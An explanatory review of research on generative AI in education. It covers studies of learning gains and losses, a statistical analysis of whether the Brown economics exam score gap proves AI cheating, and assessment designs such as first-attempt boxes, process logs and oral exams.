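Message counts don't distinguish requests for help from requests for complete answers. Chen and colleagues also used a language model to sort the proof course's chats by which of the two the student's first message made. The model classified 51 of the 106 chatbot users as having asked for a complete answer at least once. When the researchers slightly reworded the definition of a third category, for greetings and off-topic messages, the total stayed at 51, but six students moved into or out of that group.

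Students can also use a complete answer for different purposes. In one chat, a student had to find a number that leaves given remainders when divided by two other numbers. The student asked the chatbot to solve the problem and promised to "try to make sense of your solution". The chatbot gave a formula and suggested checking it, and the student replied, "Could you do the next step". The student had first proposed studying a worked example, which is a good way to learn, but then asked the chatbot to do the check, which was the step that would have counted as studying it.

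The chatbot had also swapped two quantities in its formula. If the divisors are 3 and 7 and the remainders should be 1 and 2, the correct formula gives 37. The chatbot's version gives 41, which leaves remainders of 2 and 6. So the check the student declined to do would have exposed the mistake.

In another chat, a student was working out how many five-card hands contain exactly two jacks. The classifier labelled this as seeking help because the student set out an attempt. The student chose two of the four jacks, then three of the other 12 ranks, then a suit for each, which gives 84,480 hands. The message also included the accepted answer, so the student wanted to know why the method failed. It leaves out hands in which some of the other three cards share a rank, such as two kings. The correct count is 103,776.

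The chatbot told the student the opposite, that the method counted some hands more than once. The student had done everything a teacher could ask for but came away with a wrong explanation. Counting messages would not distinguish this exchange from the first student's.

A third student said in an interview that they usually solved the homework first, and that they once asked the chatbot about an earlier week's bonus problem that was still unclear to them. If such a student asked for the full solution, the request would get the same label as one from a student who wanted an answer to hand in that evening. The assignment's deadline would distinguish the two cases better than the wording of the request.

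### Chinese pupils before and after they started using AI

Strömberg and colleagues studied far more students over a much longer period. Their data cover 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, and include homework scores, homework times and monthly closed-book exams for up to 30 months. In a June 2025 survey, about 80% of the pupils said they used generative AI and gave the month they had started.

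The researchers could not assign AI at random, so they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users' change in scores after starting) − (non-users' change over the same period)

If users' scores fall from 100 to 80 while non-users' scores stay at 100, the estimated effect is −20. Subtracting the non-users' change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a harder exam. Comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences between the groups. The estimate is the effect of AI only if the users' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the non-users'.

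About six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their monthly exam scores were 20% lower, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations of the pupils' average scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the bottom 8%.

The evidence that AI caused the fall is stronger here than in the studies of heavy users. Before they started using AI, future users had exam scores within about 0.2% of those of pupils who never used it, and the two groups' scores moved together. A pupil who lost interest in school might start using AI and also study less, which would look like an effect of AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls of 20% hardly ever happened without AI. They found only five among pupils who were not using it, and such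 falls were rare even in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils had started.

The starting dates may be wrong because they come from pupils' memories, although teachers had told them to check their account registration dates. Errors in the dates would probably blur a sudden change rather than create one. The study also covers only one county, and an effect this large needs confirmation elsewhere. As a percentage, though, the loss is close to the 17% in the Turkish experiment, which had a very different design.

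The researchers also looked at how long pupils spent on homework, which the school platform measured from when a pupil opened an assignment to when they submitted it. They concluded that 81% of AI users were probably outsourcing their homework. These pupils finished much faster than even the fastest non-users, got high homework scores and did badly in exams. The other AI users took as long as non-users and did about as well in exams, although their higher homework scores suggest that they did use AI.

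This comparison among users is closer to an association than a causal effect, since pupils chose how to work. The two groups had similar marks before they started, which makes it less likely that only weak pupils outsourced. But careful pupils may differ in ways that earlier marks don't show, such as having a parent who sits with them.

The losses averaged 27% in the social sciences, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. High-achieving pupils lost more than those who were already struggling. The loss after five months of use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers had adapted.

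Strömberg and colleagues also report large losses on the entrance exams for high school (24%) and university (18%), but only for pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier. The average loss for all users was about 7%. The larger figures are less certain because pupils sit these exams only once and very few were using AI in mid-2023.

### Studies that found a gain

Other experiments found that students learned more with a chatbot than without. Fischer, an economist at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, and her colleagues report that access to an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Students with unrestricted access did 0.21 standard deviations better than those with restricted access. The researchers had expected early access to encourage over-reliance, but found that restricting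 access led students to ask intense bursts of questions that interrupted their learning. The tutor most helped students who knew little at the start or were good at managing their own study.

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, collects such studies. Education Week reported in November 2026 that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in Stanford's collection could test cause and effect. Those 52 are the papers that met the reviewers' standard. The reviewers added 868 papers for this update, of which 201 were experiments or similar designs. A language model and then human reviewers screened those 201, and 32 passed. The collection is mostly preprints, and many of its papers aim only to describe how people use AI.

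Walker and colleagues conclude that students tend to learn more from AI when they study with it than when they have it do their work, but that neither use has consistent results. In one experiment they include, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, either with AI or with ordinary resources. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who used it mainly to draft their essays wrote better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. This last comparison has the usual weakness that the students chose how to use the AI.

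In an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026) with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. In Turkey, by contrast, students with the hint-giving chatbot did better on the test than those with ordinary ChatGPT. Walker and colleagues think the quality of the help may explain the difference, since teachers supplied the guidance behind the Turkish hints, while AI wrote the American ones. The American students given answers also received the explanation whether they wanted it or not, whereas a student using ChatGPT can ask for the answer alone.

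Some studies found neither harm nor gain. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026) in which students programmed for 90 minutes with a hint-giving tutor, with ChatGPT or with no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned significantly more. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that an AI tutor improved American middle-school pupils' results on practised material only when the pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

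One study in the review comes closer to ordinary homework, where nobody tells students how to use a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) used records from an online mathematics platform in American schools and colleges. Some of its problems were text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others depended on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems relative to the graph problems, and did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. Both kinds of problem had the same students and teachers, so a general decline in effort or ability cannot easily explain the difference.

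The studies that found gains were mostly short. Contractor and Reyes tested students again after a week, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether any gain lasts much longer. In the Chinese county, the fall in exam scores took about six months to reach its full size.

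## What can a gap between take-home and supervised scores prove?

A teacher who suspects that students used chatbots against the rules may have only two sets of scores as evidence, one from a take-home exam and one from a supervised exam. A widely reported example came from an economics class at Brown University in the United States in spring 2026. A news site published the students' scores without their names, so researchers could test how much the gap between the two sets proves.

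### The Brown midterm and final

In December 2025 a gunman killed two Brown students and wounded nine others. Some students were anxious about returning to classrooms, so Roberto Serrano let his advanced welfare economics class take the midterm at home. The exam was closed-book on their honour, and they had eleven hours for a test designed to take two. Enrolment, usually about 30, reached 86 after he announced the format.

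Serrano made this midterm harder than earlier ones, which had averaged between 65 and 80 out of 100, but the class averaged 96 and about 40 students got full marks. One question had a simple, direct proof, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026). Many students instead gave a convoluted proof by contradiction, which assumes that a claim is false and shows that this leads to an impossibility. ChatGPT produced the same proof when Serrano's graders gave it the question. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that the proof appeared in dozens of papers. Students who often studied together also handed in identical exams that lost points on the same questions.

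Serrano announced that the final would be supervised and closed-book. If its scores were roughly similar to the midterm's, he would keep the midterm grades. Otherwise he would void them and count the final for 80% of the course grade. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. The 59 who finished averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final, in a course where no earlier final had averaged below 65. Nineteen scored under 40, including three zeros, and only one student improved.

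Serrano voided the midterm, lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40 and concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "basically impossible" to explain the data without massive cheating. But his rule for voiding the midterm could not separate cheating from other causes of a gap. If the final had been 20 points harder, the rule would have voided an honest class's midterm too.

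### Comparing rankings instead of averages

Several things changed between the two exams besides supervision. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, list the time allowed, which fell from eleven hours to three, the weight of the final, the students' state of mind and possibly the difficulty. Any of these could lower an average, so they checked whether the students who did best on the midterm also did best on the final.

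Suppose three students score 98, 95 and 92 at home, and the supervised exam is 40 points harder for everyone. They score 58, 55 and 52, and the correlation between the two exams is a perfect 1. If they score 52, 58 and 55 instead, the average still falls by 40 points, but the correlation is −0.5. The two exams rank the students differently only in the second case.

In the Brown class, the correlation between take-home midterm and final scores was 0.06, so the midterm was almost useless for predicting a student's final score. Changes from midterm to final ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100, with a standard deviation of 22.8. Since 54 of the 59 midterm scores were above 90, at least 14 of the 19 students who scored under 40 on the final had scored above 90 on the midterm.

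To work out what correlation to expect from honest students, Topaz and Bahl used a standard model of exam scores. A score is the student's command of the material plus that day's luck, cut off at 0 and 100. They assumed that command varies between students with a standard deviation of 12 points and that luck has a standard deviation of 7. Without the cut-off, the expected correlation would be

correlation = 12² ÷ (12² + 7²) = 144 ÷ 193 ≈ 0.75

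The cap on scores at 100 lowers the correlation because it hides differences among the best students, and the loss of 27 students lowers it too. In classes that the researchers simulated with both effects, the correlation averaged 0.59 and was usually between about 0.4 and 0.7. The changes from midterm to final in the simulated classes had a standard deviation of about 11 points, half that in the real data.

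### Earlier research on supervised and unsupervised tests

Topaz and Bahl had no past scores from the course to check the 12 and the 7 against. They chose values that produce realistic classes and then tried many others. The best outside support comes from studies done before chatbots like ChatGPT were widely available.

In 2020, Steger and colleagues combined 49 studies of ability tests with more than 100,000 participants. In the few studies that tested the same people with and without supervision, the two scores correlated at 0.58. Chan and Ahn (2023) found almost the same correlation, 0.59, for roughly 2,000 students in 18 courses at an American university whose exams had moved online during the pandemic. Both figures are in the middle of the simulated range.

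These students may not have worked alone. Chan and Ahn took the correlation as a sign that cheating was rare or didn't help much. Newton (2023) replied that Chan and Ahn's supplementary figures showed unsupervised scores 0.4 standard deviations higher than supervised ones, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions. Both findings can be right, because the correlation would be the same if looking up answers added ten points to every unsupervised score.

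Averages from this period also show a gap, but a much smaller one than at Brown. Steger and colleagues found that people scored 0.2 standard deviations higher without supervision, mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to look up. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) compared 648 online students and found that classes supervised by webcam scored 18.6 points lower in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography than earlier classes without webcam supervision. At Brown the average fell by 47 points and the ranking almost disappeared. The loss of the ranking is more unusual, since a much harder final could by itself explain the fall in the average.

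### Shuffling the finals

A class of 59 is small enough for chance to distort a correlation. To see how much, Topaz and Bahl used a permutation test. They kept the midterm scores in place, randomly reassigned the 59 final scores and recalculated the correlation, repeating this 100,000 times. Shuffling breaks any connection between a student's two scores but leaves both sets of scores unchanged, including the many perfect midterm scores.

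The correlation fell between −0.25 and 0.26 in 95% of the shuffles. The real value of 0.06 is unremarkable, since about 65% of shuffles gave a correlation at least as far from zero. A second version of the test, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, found no relationship either.

To check whether the test could detect a real correlation, the researchers also ran it on simulated classes with correlations of known strength. When the correlation before the cut-off was 0.5, near the bottom of what honest exams should show, the test detected it in 93% of classes. It did so in 46% of classes at 0.3 and 23% at 0.2. The Brown scores are therefore good evidence against an ordinary correlation between the two exams, but the test could easily have missed a weak one. The usual formula for 59 students gives a plausible range of about −0.20 to 0.31 for the true correlation. This range is approximate,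 partly because some study partners handed in identical papers and so were not independent cases.

### Simulated classes without outside help

Topaz and Bahl then made the simulation as favorable as they could to the innocent explanations. They made the simulated final hard enough for the class average to fall from 95.7 to 48.8. They counted a simulated class as a match if its correlation was 0.06 or lower and its score changes were at least as spread out as the real ones.

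No class matched unless luck accounted for more than half of the variation in scores. The share of classes that matched exceeded 10% only when luck accounted for almost two-thirds or more. An exam like that would measure very little, and if the same class took it twice under supervision, the two sets of scores would be only weakly correlated.

The researchers also simulated 300 classes for each of several other situations, with luck back at 7 points:

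| Situation | Average correlation | Standard deviation of changes | Matching classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drops by about the same amount | 0.60 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Drops differ between students, with a standard deviation of 20 points | 0.34 | 22.2 | 2 |
| Pairs of students hand in the same midterm | 0.43 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Final tests partly different knowledge (correlation 0.5 with the midterm's) | 0.33 | 20.8 | 2 |
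| Final tests largely different knowledge (correlation 0.25) | 0.16 | 22.1 | 30 |
| Final tests unrelated knowledge (correlation 0) | 0.01 | 22.9 | 124 |
| The real class | 0.06 | 22.8 | |

### How the other explanations fare

A harder final takes points from everybody, so it explains the lower average but not the lost ranking. General exam anxiety doesn't explain the lost ranking either, and its usual effect is modest. A 2018 review that Topaz and Bahl cite found a correlation of −0.24 between test anxiety and achievement among post-secondary students.

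But anxiety after a shooting would not affect everyone equally. Two of Serrano's students were among the wounded, and others may have found the exam room unbearable. The second row of the table covers this possibility. Even when some simulated students' scores fell 40 points more than others', only two classes in 300 matched.

Critics also pointed out that a student with a score near 100 has little room to improve. This helps explain why only one student did, but the simulations already include the cut-off at 100. A related argument is that very high scores are partly due to luck, which does not last. That affects single students much more than a whole class. If luck typically shifts each student's score by 7 points, it would seldom shift the average of 86 students by more than a point and a half.

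Withdrawals could have lowered the final average if the strongest students left. The researchers simulated this by removing either the 27 most able students or the 27 with the highest midterm scores, and the ranking of the rest held. They could not simulate more complicated patterns, such as students leaving because they expected to do badly. The larger enrolment may also have brought in weaker students, which could explain a lower final average than in past years, but they should have had lower midterm scores too.

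Extra time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Topaz and Bahl's simulations give every student the same bonus for working at home, but eleven hours may help slow or weak students most and bring everyone close to full marks. The remaining differences in scores would then come mostly from careless slips and would be poor predictors of final exam scores. But for extra time to explain the Brown scores, many students who could not reach 40 under supervision would have had to score above 90 alone, without books, on a midterm designed to be harder than usual, which seems unlikely for so many of them.

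Apart from outside help, the strongest remaining explanation is that the final tested different knowledge from the midterm. Three rows of the table cover this case. A moderate overlap of 0.5 almost never produced the Brown pattern, so how well students knew the midterm's material would have to be nearly unrelated to how well they knew the final's. Most courses cover new topics after the midterm, but students who understood the early topics tend to do better on the later ones. Serrano wrote both exams for the same course, and Topaz and Bahl know of no public account that the final covered different material. Outsiders can't rule out this explanation without a question-by-question comparison.

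The scores support the conclusion that the two exams measured the same thing in the same students to a lesser degree than two exams in one course normally do. Outside help on the midterm would produce this result, and so would unrelated exams. The scores also can't show whether any help came from a chatbot or a friend. Pairs of students sharing their work did not produce the pattern in the simulations, because a shared paper still reflects what the pair knows, but a single good paper passed around a large group could.

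### Why the scores cannot count the students who used AI

Topaz and Bahl's most elaborate step was to fit a mixture model, which assumes that a class can contain two kinds of score pairs. In a linked pair, both scores depend on how well the student knows the material, while in an unlinked pair, the midterm does not help predict the final. The mix that made the 59 real pairs most probable put 96.5% of the weight on unlinked pairs.

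The result does not show that 57 of the 59 students cheated. When the researchers fitted the model to simulated classes in which every student worked alone, the average weight on unlinked pairs still ranged from 16% to 85%, depending on the situation. Part of the reason is that the unlinked kind can have a different average and spread for each exam, so it easily fits midterms crowded near 100 alongside finals scattered from 0 to 95. The linked kind can't fit that pattern because its spread is fixed.

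The real figure is also unstable. The researchers rebuilt the class 2,000 times by drawing 59 of the real pairs at random, with repeats, and the weight mostly fell between 64% and 100%. A simpler model with no groups, in which the two exams are unrelated for everybody, described the scores just as well, and one with a weak connection between the exams did nearly as well. So the analysis neither confirms nor refutes Serrano's figure of at least 50 students.

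His figure also includes students who left and have no final scores. About 22 of these 27 students had full marks on the midterm, which looks suspicious because a student who had earned 100 should have had the least to fear from a supervised exam. Some may still have enrolled because they dreaded exam rooms after the shooting, and left when the format changed. The published counts are also only approximate. The released data contain 23 perfect midterms among the students who finished, and adding the 22 among those who left gives 45, not the published 40.

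Single pairs of scores are even less informative. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* suggests that only two students probably took the exams without AI, one who scored 95.5 and then 95, and another who scored 55 and then 59. This assumes that an honest student's scores would hardly change. Under Topaz and Bahl's assumptions, about 69% of honest students would score within ten points of their midterm on the final in an ordinary year. If the final were 20 points harder, only about 15% would. The student who scored 95.5 and then 95 could also have used ChatGPT on the midterm and studied hard afterwards.

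### What the shared proof adds

The convoluted proof is evidence about the cause of the gap, which the scores can't provide. A final on different material could explain a lower correlation between the scores, but not why dozens of midterms contained ChatGPT's argument. How strong this evidence is depends on how many students would have written the same proof without help. Serrano's description of the direct proof as very simple suggests that few would, but nobody has published a figure. He could estimate one from exams he gave before ChatGPT, if any included the same question or a similar one.

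The proof shows where the argument probably came from, but not necessarily who asked for it. Study partners submitted identical papers, so one student may have consulted ChatGPT and passed the answer on. Copying that answer would still break a rule of a closed-book exam, but a different rule from the one against using AI. A student could also have learned the argument legitimately before the exam. One Brown student told The Brown Daily Herald that economics students get practice exams. Someone who had worked through a similar problem with ChatGPT while revising might have remembered its method.

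If students who wrote the convoluted proof fell much further on the final than students who wrote the direct one, the difference would be hard to blame on difficulty or anxiety, since both groups sat the same final. The released data contain only each student's two scores, so outsiders can't make this comparison, but Serrano or the university could, as they have the papers. Even a clear difference between the groups would allow for exceptions in each.

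### What a case against one student would need

After Serrano went public, Brown's committee on academic misconduct asked him for a separate complaint against each student and copies of their exams. He suspected that the committee would just run the exams through AI detectors. Topaz and Bahl think the demand for individual evidence is sound, because even a perfect analysis of the class can't identify which students did their own work. Voiding the midterm for everyone avoided accusing any individual, but any student who had earned a high mark without help lost it too.

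A case against one student would have to start from her exam paper. The convoluted proof would count for more if it used ChatGPT's wording or notation, and more still if several of her other answers also followed its replies. The committee would need to know how often ChatGPT gives that proof, since its answers vary, and whether the student's friends submitted the same text. Rough work, revision notes or a timestamped chat log could show whether she had the argument before the exam began. Her final would help if it contained a similar problem, because an attempt at the same kind of proof is much more comparable to the disputed answer than a total score is. The committee could also ask her why she chose a contradiction argument, though she may have learned the reason since.

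## How can an assessment be designed so that the student's own reasoning shows?

Serrano had to look for signs of his students' reasoning after they had handed in their papers. A teacher who plans ahead can collect some of this evidence while students are still working, by changing when they can use the chatbot, what they have to write down, or who is in the room. These changes all take time, and researchers have rarely tested how well they show whether the reasoning in an answer is the student's own.

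### A first attempt before the chatbot opens

The simplest change is to add a box where students write what they can before they get the chatbot. Without that first answer, a marker can't tell whether a student adopted the chatbot's answer or already agreed with it. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a classroom study that used this order for an argumentative essay. Students wrote a first version without notes, search engines or AI, and began chatting with the assigned chatbot only when they thought the essay was ready. They could then revise and resubmit, so a marker with both versions could see what changed.

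In Chen and colleagues' proof course, the homework-feedback tool required students to make an attempt. The chatbot only had instructions to withhold complete steps, and one student got them by repeatedly demanding the answer. Requiring an attempt is therefore safer than telling a chatbot to withhold steps.

At home, though, students may get their first attempt from another chatbot. Topaz and Bahl cite a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. A first-attempt box is good evidence of students' own reasoning only if someone supervises them or they have nothing to gain by faking the attempt.

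The box also takes time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 online participants play city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a polluting company's clean-up offer. The score was mainly the number of valid arguments drawn from seven documents. Some participants had a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the session, and some never.

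In an untimed pilot, people needed about 20 minutes. When participants had only 10 minutes, those with the chatbot in the first third averaged 3.8 points and those without one averaged 2.75. People who got it late also did worse than those who started with it. When participants had 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to write the better essays. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

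Adding a first attempt to an already tight quiz will therefore probably lower scores. This isn't entirely bad for the marker, because some of the extra points students earned under time pressure came from the chatbot. But a teacher who wants to know what students can do with enough time should lengthen the quiz or cut a question.

### Marking the working

Teachers can also give marks for the steps and reasons behind an answer. In the entropy question, this would at least show whether the student converted the temperature. But a student can paste in a chatbot's working as easily as its answer.

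Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, report an example from a workshop where about 70 computing teachers compared methods. The instructor of a 700-student systems programming course graded a written explanation of each final project, with a short demonstration video, instead of the code. Many video scripts were AI-written, but most students had put enough thought into them for the videos to make sense. When she later inspected the code, it clearly didn't meet the specification. Failure rates on the in-person tests also rose, which she attributed to students deluding themselves that they were learning. Grading took an enormous amount of her time, mostly because she had to coach her teaching assistants through an unfamiliar marking scheme.

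A student's working is better evidence when the student has to answer a question about one particular step on the spot. Chen and colleagues suggest that teachers ask students to explain a step the chatbot supplied. For the student who miscounted the card hands with exactly two jacks, they propose asking whether the method includes hands whose other cards contain a pair. The student can't answer that by repeating the chatbot's explanation, especially since the explanation was wrong.

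### One logged workspace, with the task in steps

If students write and chat with the AI in the same window, the teacher can match each reply with what the student did next. The web programming class that Jin and colleagues studied worked this way. Each step of the task needed one piece of knowledge, so the researchers could see which step each request concerned.

Their public dataset holds 1,362 chat entries and 2,708 code edits from 79 students, or about 50 records per student for a 20-minute activity. A teacher could not read that much for every class, so checking the log only when an answer raises a question would be more practical.

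Splitting the task also removes some of the reasoning, because deciding what the steps should be is often the hardest part. One workshop participant assigned a scaled-down commercial system that he had deliberately made too big for students to finish, and he expected them to use AI. The models he had tried handled two connected problems badly, so students had to break the project up before giving any of it to AI. He realised during the discussion that he had been teaching them how to break up a problem. Releasing the project in small steps would have given him a clearer log of their work but tested less. The models' weakness may not last, and participants thought that programming assignments designed to resist AI might work for about a semester.

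### Four principles for using process data

Logs can reveal that a large block of text arrived at once, but not why. Davalos and Zhang therefore propose four principles for any course that uses them:

- Tell students in advance, in plain language, what the software records.
- Show students the same timeline that the teacher sees.
- Use a flag to start a conversation, never as a verdict.
- Measure how often the software wrongly flags each group of students before using it.

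The second and third principles work together. If the student can see the jump in the timeline, she can offer an innocent explanation, for example that she pasted in the instructor's template. The teacher may then drop the matter or turn it into feedback.

The fourth is necessary because people type differently. First- and second-language writers, for example, differ in how often they pause and how much they write between pauses. Suppose a rule wrongly flags 1% of the 160 first-language writers in a class and 10% of the 40 second-language writers. It wrongly flags fewer than 3% of the class overall, but about 70% of those flags fall on the second-language writers, who are a fifth of the class.

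Some students will object to any recording of how they type. Davalos and Zhang reply that their measures use only how much text changed and when, at intervals as long as 45 seconds, and not what students wrote. Many editors that save automatically could already supply this. This partly answers the objection, but a record without the content can only catch wholesale pasting. To find out whether a student adopted one formula, the teacher needs the chat and the text, and collecting those is much more intrusive.

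### A similar question without the chatbot

A follow-up question without the chatbot tests whether students can do the work alone. Chen and colleagues' exams did this with new questions of the same type as the homework. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), 112 German ninth-graders prepared with an AI assistant during a mathematics lesson and then took a test without it. Only 95 completed both the pre-test and the post-test, so even a design that fits into an ordinary lesson can lose about 15% of its students.

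If the follow-up question differs from the first only in its numbers, a student can copy the pattern of the chatbot's solution from memory, but if it differs too much, a student may fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Asking it a week later makes copying from memory less likely but gives students time to learn the method.

### The entropy question, redesigned

The quiz question about entropy can combine a first-attempt box with a follow-up. The original asks how fast entropy rises in a room at 20 °C when 100 joules of heat flow into it every second. In a supervised room, it might become:

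1. **Before the chatbot opens (3 minutes).** Write down how you would work this out, with any formula you know and an answer if you have one. If you can't start, say what you are missing. You get credit for a serious attempt, right or wrong.
2. **With the chatbot (5 minutes).** Submit your answer and the temperature you used.
3. **After the chatbot closes (2 minutes).** Heat leaks into a freezer at −18 °C at 51 joules per second. How fast does the entropy inside rise?

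The correct answer to the follow-up is 51/255, or 0.20 joules per kelvin per second. A student who leaves the temperature in Celsius gets 51/(−18), or about −2.8, which would mean that adding heat lowers the entropy. An attentive student could notice the mistake from the negative sign.

In the table, every student asks the chatbot only for the formula. Without the extra parts, a marker would see just the second column.

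| Case | Answer with the chatbot | First attempt | Follow-up | What the marker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100/293 | 100/293 | 0.20 | worked it out first and used the chatbot to check |
| B | 100/293 | "I don't know the formula" | 0.20 | took the formula from the chatbot and can now use it |
| C | 100/293 | "I don't know the formula" | −2.8 | took the formula and can't yet use it alone; the conversion may be someone else's |
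| D | 100/20 | 100/20 | −2.8 | made the Celsius mistake before the chat |
| E | 100/20 | "I don't know the formula" | −2.8 | took the formula and added the Celsius mistake |
| F | 100/293 | blank | 0.20 | unclear: learned it in the chat, or knew it and skipped the box |

Cases A, B, C and F have the same chat and answer, but the new parts distinguish A, B and C from one another. They also distinguish D from E, the two possible histories of an answer like the one Zheng and colleagues described inconsistently. Case F remains unresolved because nobody can make a student write down everything she knows. Case B is also less certain than it looks because the follow-up comes only minutes after the chat.

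A teacher who doubts that B understands the formula could ask a harder question, such as how fast total entropy rises when 100 joules per second pass through a wall from a room at 20 °C to the air outside at 0 °C. Each second, the room loses 100/293 J/K of entropy and the outside air gains 100/273 J/K, so the total rises by about 0.025 J/K. To answer, the student has to know the formula and also see that the heat leaves one place and enters another. But a student who never used the chatbot may also miss this.

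The new version takes about ten minutes, so three such questions would fill a 30-minute session like those at Johns Hopkins. Two would be safer, because internet delays occasionally disrupted those sessions and some students need more time than others. If the quiz is meant to measure what students can do alone, most of the marks should go to the follow-up.

### Short oral questioning

A teacher can find out more by talking to the student, because she can respond to what the student says, as in a viva, an oral exam on submitted work. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) notes that, apart from doctoral theses, universities often reserve vivas for marks near a grade boundary or unusual circumstances. A viva typically takes a lot of time, needs more than one examiner and depends on the examiners' judgement. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews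 studies of oral exams in computing and finds the same two limits: examiners' hours grow with class size, and marks are consistent only when examiners follow a script.

Barba and Stegner (2026), in *The Conversational Exam*, tried to overcome both limits in a George Washington University engineering course on numerical computing in Python. They examined 58 students in groups of five or six, in ten half-hour sessions over two days. One instructor asked the questions, a second marked, and a teaching assistant kept time and handled the equipment. All the students in a group shared their screens, so the examiners could see if anyone opened a chatbot.

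Each student drew a question from a paper bag, read it aloud, and wrote the code while explaining it. Students had two minutes for the first question and three for the second, which was harder. For every question, the examiners had prepared a hint, an easier version and a harder follow-up. In one question, the student had to give a matrix that stretches a vector fourfold in one direction and halves it in the other. In the follow-up, the student had to give the matrix that would undo this. A student who had only memorised how to enter a matrix would probably get stuck on the follow-up.

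During the exam, students could ask AI to explain an error message after their code had failed, why an attempt hadn't worked, or a concept from their own notes, and to clarify the documentation. They could not ask it to write code, or ask how to solve a problem before trying it themselves. These rules also put the student's attempt before the chatbot's help, and the examiners could enforce them because they were watching.

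The class averaged around 80% over two rounds of the exam. Examiners rated each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria, so the lowest possible score was 25% and a student rated "proficient" on everything would get 75%. The average was therefore slightly better than proficient. Barba and Stegner concluded that the format works and that it was clear who had engaged with the course.

However, they had no comparison group and don't report checking the marks against another test of the same students. The average could reflect good preparation, generous marking or helpful hints. A few students who did badly called the random questions unfair, with some justification, since someone who can answer 80% of the questions in the bags has a 64% chance of being able to answer both of the questions she gets and a 4% chance of being able to answer neither.

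The format reduced the workload. Three staff worked for five hours, or about 15 minutes of staff time per student, although each student answered questions for only about five minutes. The team also had to write 60 questions with solutions and marking sheets beforehand, with some help from AI.

### Letting software ask the questions

AI can also conduct the oral exam. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a course on AI products at New York University where students handed in good analyses, but many could not explain a single decision from them in class. The researchers, who teach the course, replaced the final exam with an oral exam in which a voice program asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. Three language models marked each transcript separately, read each other's marks and reasons,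 and revised their own marks. One of them then set the final grade.

The 36 students in autumn 2025 talked for an average of 22 minutes, and the 37 students in spring 2026 talked for an average of 30 minutes. Marking cost less than a dollar per exam, plus a $99 monthly subscription for the voice service. The researchers estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the first class. Writing a new exam took four to eight hours, so the workload objection is much weaker here.

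Doubts about the marks remain. In the first class, the three models initially gave the same score on only 29% of the items in the marking scheme, but on 74% after reading each other's reasons. In the second class, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that the models may simply have drifted towards each other. Even genuine agreement among three models doesn't prove that a good human examiner would give the same mark.

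The voice exam also needs supervision. Students chose when to take it during a nine-day period, and had to record themselves by webcam and microphone to discourage outside help. Some will dislike being recorded more than having their typing logged, and a student could still read answers from a screen outside the camera's view.

### Anxiety and disability

Oral exams can make students nervous, and a student who freezes may look like one who didn't do the work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* reviews a study of oral exams run by teaching assistants in courses with hundreds of students. Stress fell after the first exam, which is a reason to hold an ungraded practice round. Barba and Stegner held one in class, with students rehearsing in pairs with Google's Gemini, but the format still felt alien to many.

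Practice doesn't remove the problem entirely. Workshop participants described students who had done the work but broke down when asked what would happen if part of it were different. Akbar and colleagues note that students who can't explain a system may have weak understanding, weak communication skills or both. After a poor answer, an examiner can offer a hint, ask an easier question or request a written explanation. One bad answer about a submitted project shouldn't count as proof that someone else wrote it.

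Disabled students may need more than a practice round. To give students extra time without the group knowing, Barba and Stegner stopped every student's timer at the same point, then kept watching those with extra time for another minute or two. One student complained, preferring the extra time to be visible. For the second round, each student entitled to extra time had to agree to a visibly different timer, and the arrangements took several calls with the disability office. The instructors may apply for an exemption from accommodations that would fundamentally change what the course requires. Offering those students a private session seems better, though it takes more staff time.

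### Supervised exams and what universities are doing

A fully supervised exam without a chatbot gives the clearest evidence of what a student can do alone. But it doesn't show how a student works with one, and long, open-ended tasks don't fit into it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos rejected this option because their questions about students' own projects would not work in a timed exam without materials.

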